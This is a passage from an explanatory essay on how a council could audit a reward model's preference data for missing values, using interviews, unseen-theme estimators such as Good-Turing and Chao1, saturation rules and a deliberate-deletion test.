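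People can also correct the model as it learns. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model suggested reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, participants saw in plain language what the model would infer from it and could remove or change the inference. In preregistered experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and participants' corrections improved them further.

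A wheelchair user could use such a screen to delete the inference that she loves long journeys. She couldn't add her sister as a reason, because people can only correct dimensions that the language model has already generated. For chatbot answers, these dimensions captured just 6% of the variation between options. Adding a blank box for other reasons would be a simple improvement.

Simulated interviews with residents would be a poor substitute for real ones, because an audit based on them might find a value that nobody holds. *SimInter* (2026) uses film viewers' records to simulate interviews with them. An automated auditor raised 676 objections to 300 of these interviews, and more than half concerned caricature, mostly invented reasons for a viewer's tastes. For example, one simulated viewer explained a dislike of two comedies by calling them "loud and obnoxious", although the real person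 liked similarly broad ones.

Even real interviews miss people who don't attend and needs that people take for granted. The council could start with residents who don't rate answers and visit some of them at home, since anyone who can't use the rating screen may not be able to use a video call either.

### Estimating what nobody has mentioned

Interviews produce a list of themes, but the council also needs to know how much the list leaves out. Statistics can help a little, even with values nobody mentioned.

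Nine of the value categories that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for in PRISM, including self-respect, forgiveness and a sense of belonging, never came up in 1,500 answers. If a share $p$ of people would mention a value, the chance that none of 1,500 people mentions it is $(1-p)^{1500}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.2%, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.2% of people like PRISM's participants would mention any given one of these values when asked the same question.

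The share who hold the value could be much larger, depending on how many of them would think to mention it:

| Holders who would mention the value | Highest share of people who could hold it |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.2% |
| One in five | 1% |
| One in twenty | 4% |
| One in a hundred | 20% |

If one in twenty people who hold the value mention it, 60 of the 1,500 participants could hold it and there would still be almost a 5% chance that none mentioned it. The council can roughly estimate this rate by asking residents it knows need step-free access the same open question and counting how many mention it.

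Whether a category comes out empty also depends on the coder. The language model that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used as a second reader assigned categories more liberally than the human coder did, so a more liberal reading might have found examples of some categories that the human coder left empty.

#### Themes seen only once

Zero counts only cover values that somebody has already listed. For themes that nobody has thought of, one can borrow a method from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many butterfly species they failed to catch. This method, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the number of things seen exactly once.

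Suppose the council interviews 200 residents and records ten mentions from each, with these invented results:

| Times a theme came up | Number of themes | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| Twice | 16 | 32 |
| 3 to 20 times | 30 | 328 |
| More than 20 times | 14 | 1,600 |
| Total | 100 | 2,000 |

If we set one mention aside at random, its theme is missing from the rest only if nobody else raised it. That is true of 40 mentions in 2,000. The estimated chance that the next mention will be new is therefore

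$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{40}{2000} = 2\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of themes seen once and $n$ is the number of mentions. With ten mentions per interview, nearly one interview in five would still produce something new.

Two per cent of mentions may also contain a great many themes. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, describe the Chao 1 estimator, which puts the number of unseen species at about

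$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{40^2}{2\times 16} = 50$$

where $f_2$ is the number seen twice. On this estimate, the council has found 100 of about 150 themes. Schmitz and Rahmann report that simple methods based on things seen once tend to underestimate the total when the population is varied and the sample small, so 50 may be too low.

The estimates are sensitive to coding mistakes. Schmitz and Rahmann warn that DNA sequencing errors can add species that don't exist, and coding mistakes can add false themes in the same way. If ten of the 40 single mentions were unusual wordings of common themes, the estimated share of new mentions would drop to 1.5%, and the estimated number of unseen themes would drop from 50 to 28.

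The Good-Turing estimate assumes a random sample, and it predicts only what more interviews of the same kind would find. If the council interviewed only people who could climb the steps to the interview room, the estimate would apply only to people who can climb them. Mentions from the same resident also aren't independent, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 2,000 independent mentions.

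A second source of themes gives a partial check on how many were missed. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) uses capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. If one person names 15 illnesses, another names 31, and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is $15 \times 31 / 5 = 93$. The council could compare themes from its interviews with themes from residents' letters of complaint. But well-known themes are likely to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

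#### When interviews stop producing new themes

Qualitative researchers often stop interviewing at "saturation", the point where further interviews add little. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) offers a rule for deciding when this has happened. In its hypothetical example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes, and the researcher stops when the next two interviews add fewer than 5% of that number. Interviews five and six add seven new themes (19%), so the researcher continues. Interviews seven and eight add one (3%), so the researcher stops.

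This rule can end interviewing too early for the council's purpose. Guest and colleagues tested it by reshuffling real interviews thousands of times. With 40 African American men in the southeastern United States, whom they describe as a very similar group, the rule would typically have ended interviewing after six or seven interviews, which produced about 80% of the themes in the full set. With a more varied group of women from Kenya and South Africa, it would have ended interviewing after eight to 12 interviews, which produced only 62% to 71% of the themes. They acknowledge that nobody can know what further interviews would have added without doing them.

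Finding rare themes takes far more interviews than finding common ones. Weller and colleagues cite a calculation that 14 interviews have a 95% chance of including a theme that one person in five would raise, while a theme that one in a hundred would raise requires 299 interviews for the same chance.

Short answers make the problem worse and harder to notice. Weller and colleagues analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or things that mothers do. Full lists from ten people captured 95% of the most important items, but lists of only three items per person captured 53%. Yet saturation came sooner when people said less. A survey that collects forty words from each person could therefore seem complete because nobody had room to say anything unusual.

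*Sample Size Determination Across Study Designs in Health Professions Education Research* reports criticism of saturation as vague and inconsistently applied, and suggests that studies with broad aims or weak interviews need more participants. The council's question is very broad, so the council should base the number of interviews on the rarest theme it wants to find.

### Removing a known group on purpose

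An audit that finds no gaps in the data is reassuring only if it would have found a gap had there been one. The council can test this by removing the data from a group it knows about and giving the rest to auditors who don't know what was removed.

A team might test its audit on twenty copies of its data. Ten copies would each leave out a different group, such as wheelchair users, people with hearing loss or parents with prams. The other ten would lose the same number of comparisons, chosen at random. The auditors would run their usual tests on each copy, then say whether a group was missing and what it cared about. The audit might pass if they identified at least eight of the ten missing groups and raised no more than one false alarm. An audit that finds a missing group only half the time would have about a 5% chance of finding eight or more.

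Good auditors might identify an obvious missing group, such as wheelchair users, without looking at the data. The audit should therefore have to outperform a second team that guesses what is missing without seeing any data. Less obvious groups, such as people who can't use a route at certain hours because of their medication, make a better test.

The council should also vary what it removes. If it deletes only the wheelchair users' choices, the remaining answers still mention steps and ramps, and the auditors may notice that these features hardly affect anyone's choices. If it deletes those answers too, nothing in the data points to the issue, and only the interviews can reveal it. Looking for disagreement should work poorly in both cases, because the choices of the people who disagreed have been removed.

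Researchers have used related checks with known answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method for extracting written principles from preference data, includes a test on artificial feedback generated from principles the researchers already knew. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly hid a label that they could later consult. Both experiments test whether a method can find something that is in the data, whereas the council would use the deletion test proposed here to learn whether its audit can detect something missing from the data.

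A method that passed this test could still miss values that nobody has identified, because the council can only delete a group it already knows about. Those values may be harder to find because nobody has noticed them.

### An audit of the city assistant

The council should decide what results would count before it looks at its data, or it may be tempted to explain away whatever it finds. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but these would be reasonable:

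| Test | Evidence of omission | Evidence against | Use on preference data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained disagreement | A theme is at least twice as common in the 50 answers with the widest spreads as in 50 random ones, and raters say it mattered | No theme is | Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the method on HH-RLHF |
| Interviews and features | Residents who raised a theme choose the answer that includes it at least 80% of the time, but the model favours it less than 60% of the time | The model favours it at least 80% of the time | Movva and colleagues extracted features from seven datasets; the comparison with outside interviews is a proposal |
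| Unseen themes | Over 2% of further mentions would be new, so the search is incomplete | Under 0.5% would be new | Proposal, using established methods from other fields |
| Deliberate deletion | None by itself | Auditors find at least eight of ten missing groups, so a clean result carries weight | Proposal, with related checks on known answers |

The council would run the deletion test first. If the auditors failed it, they could still report omissions they found, but the council couldn't treat a lack of findings as evidence that nothing was missing.

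Next the council would interview 300 residents, enough for a 95% chance of hearing any given theme that one in a hundred would raise. Suppose 12 of them say they need somewhere to sit along the way. No pair of answers in the preference data differs on seating, so the council writes 40 new pairs that do and asks the 12 residents to judge them. The residents choose the route with a bench 90% of the time, while the reward model scores it higher 45% of the time, which meets the threshold for an omission. To correct the omission, the council would have to generate answers that mention benches and have people who need benches rate them.

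The search for disagreement might well have found nothing, because nobody who needed a bench had rated any answers. That wouldn't count against the finding, since the test can't detect disagreement from people who gave no ratings. One confirmed omission shows that the model has missed something, but the council would need good results on all four tests before it could pass the model. Even then, it could claim only that it had found no omitted value that at least one in a hundred of the residents it could reach would mention.

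The council also has to decide in advance how broadly to define a theme. One tenant might say she wants to stay near her sister, another that a neighbour has looked after his spare key for thirty years, and a third that she visits her husband's grave every morning. If the coders treat these as three themes, each has a single mention and seems too rare to act on. Grouping them as a wish to stay near someone or something irreplaceable lets the council test whether its reward model favours an assistant that asks about such ties before recommending a flat across the city.
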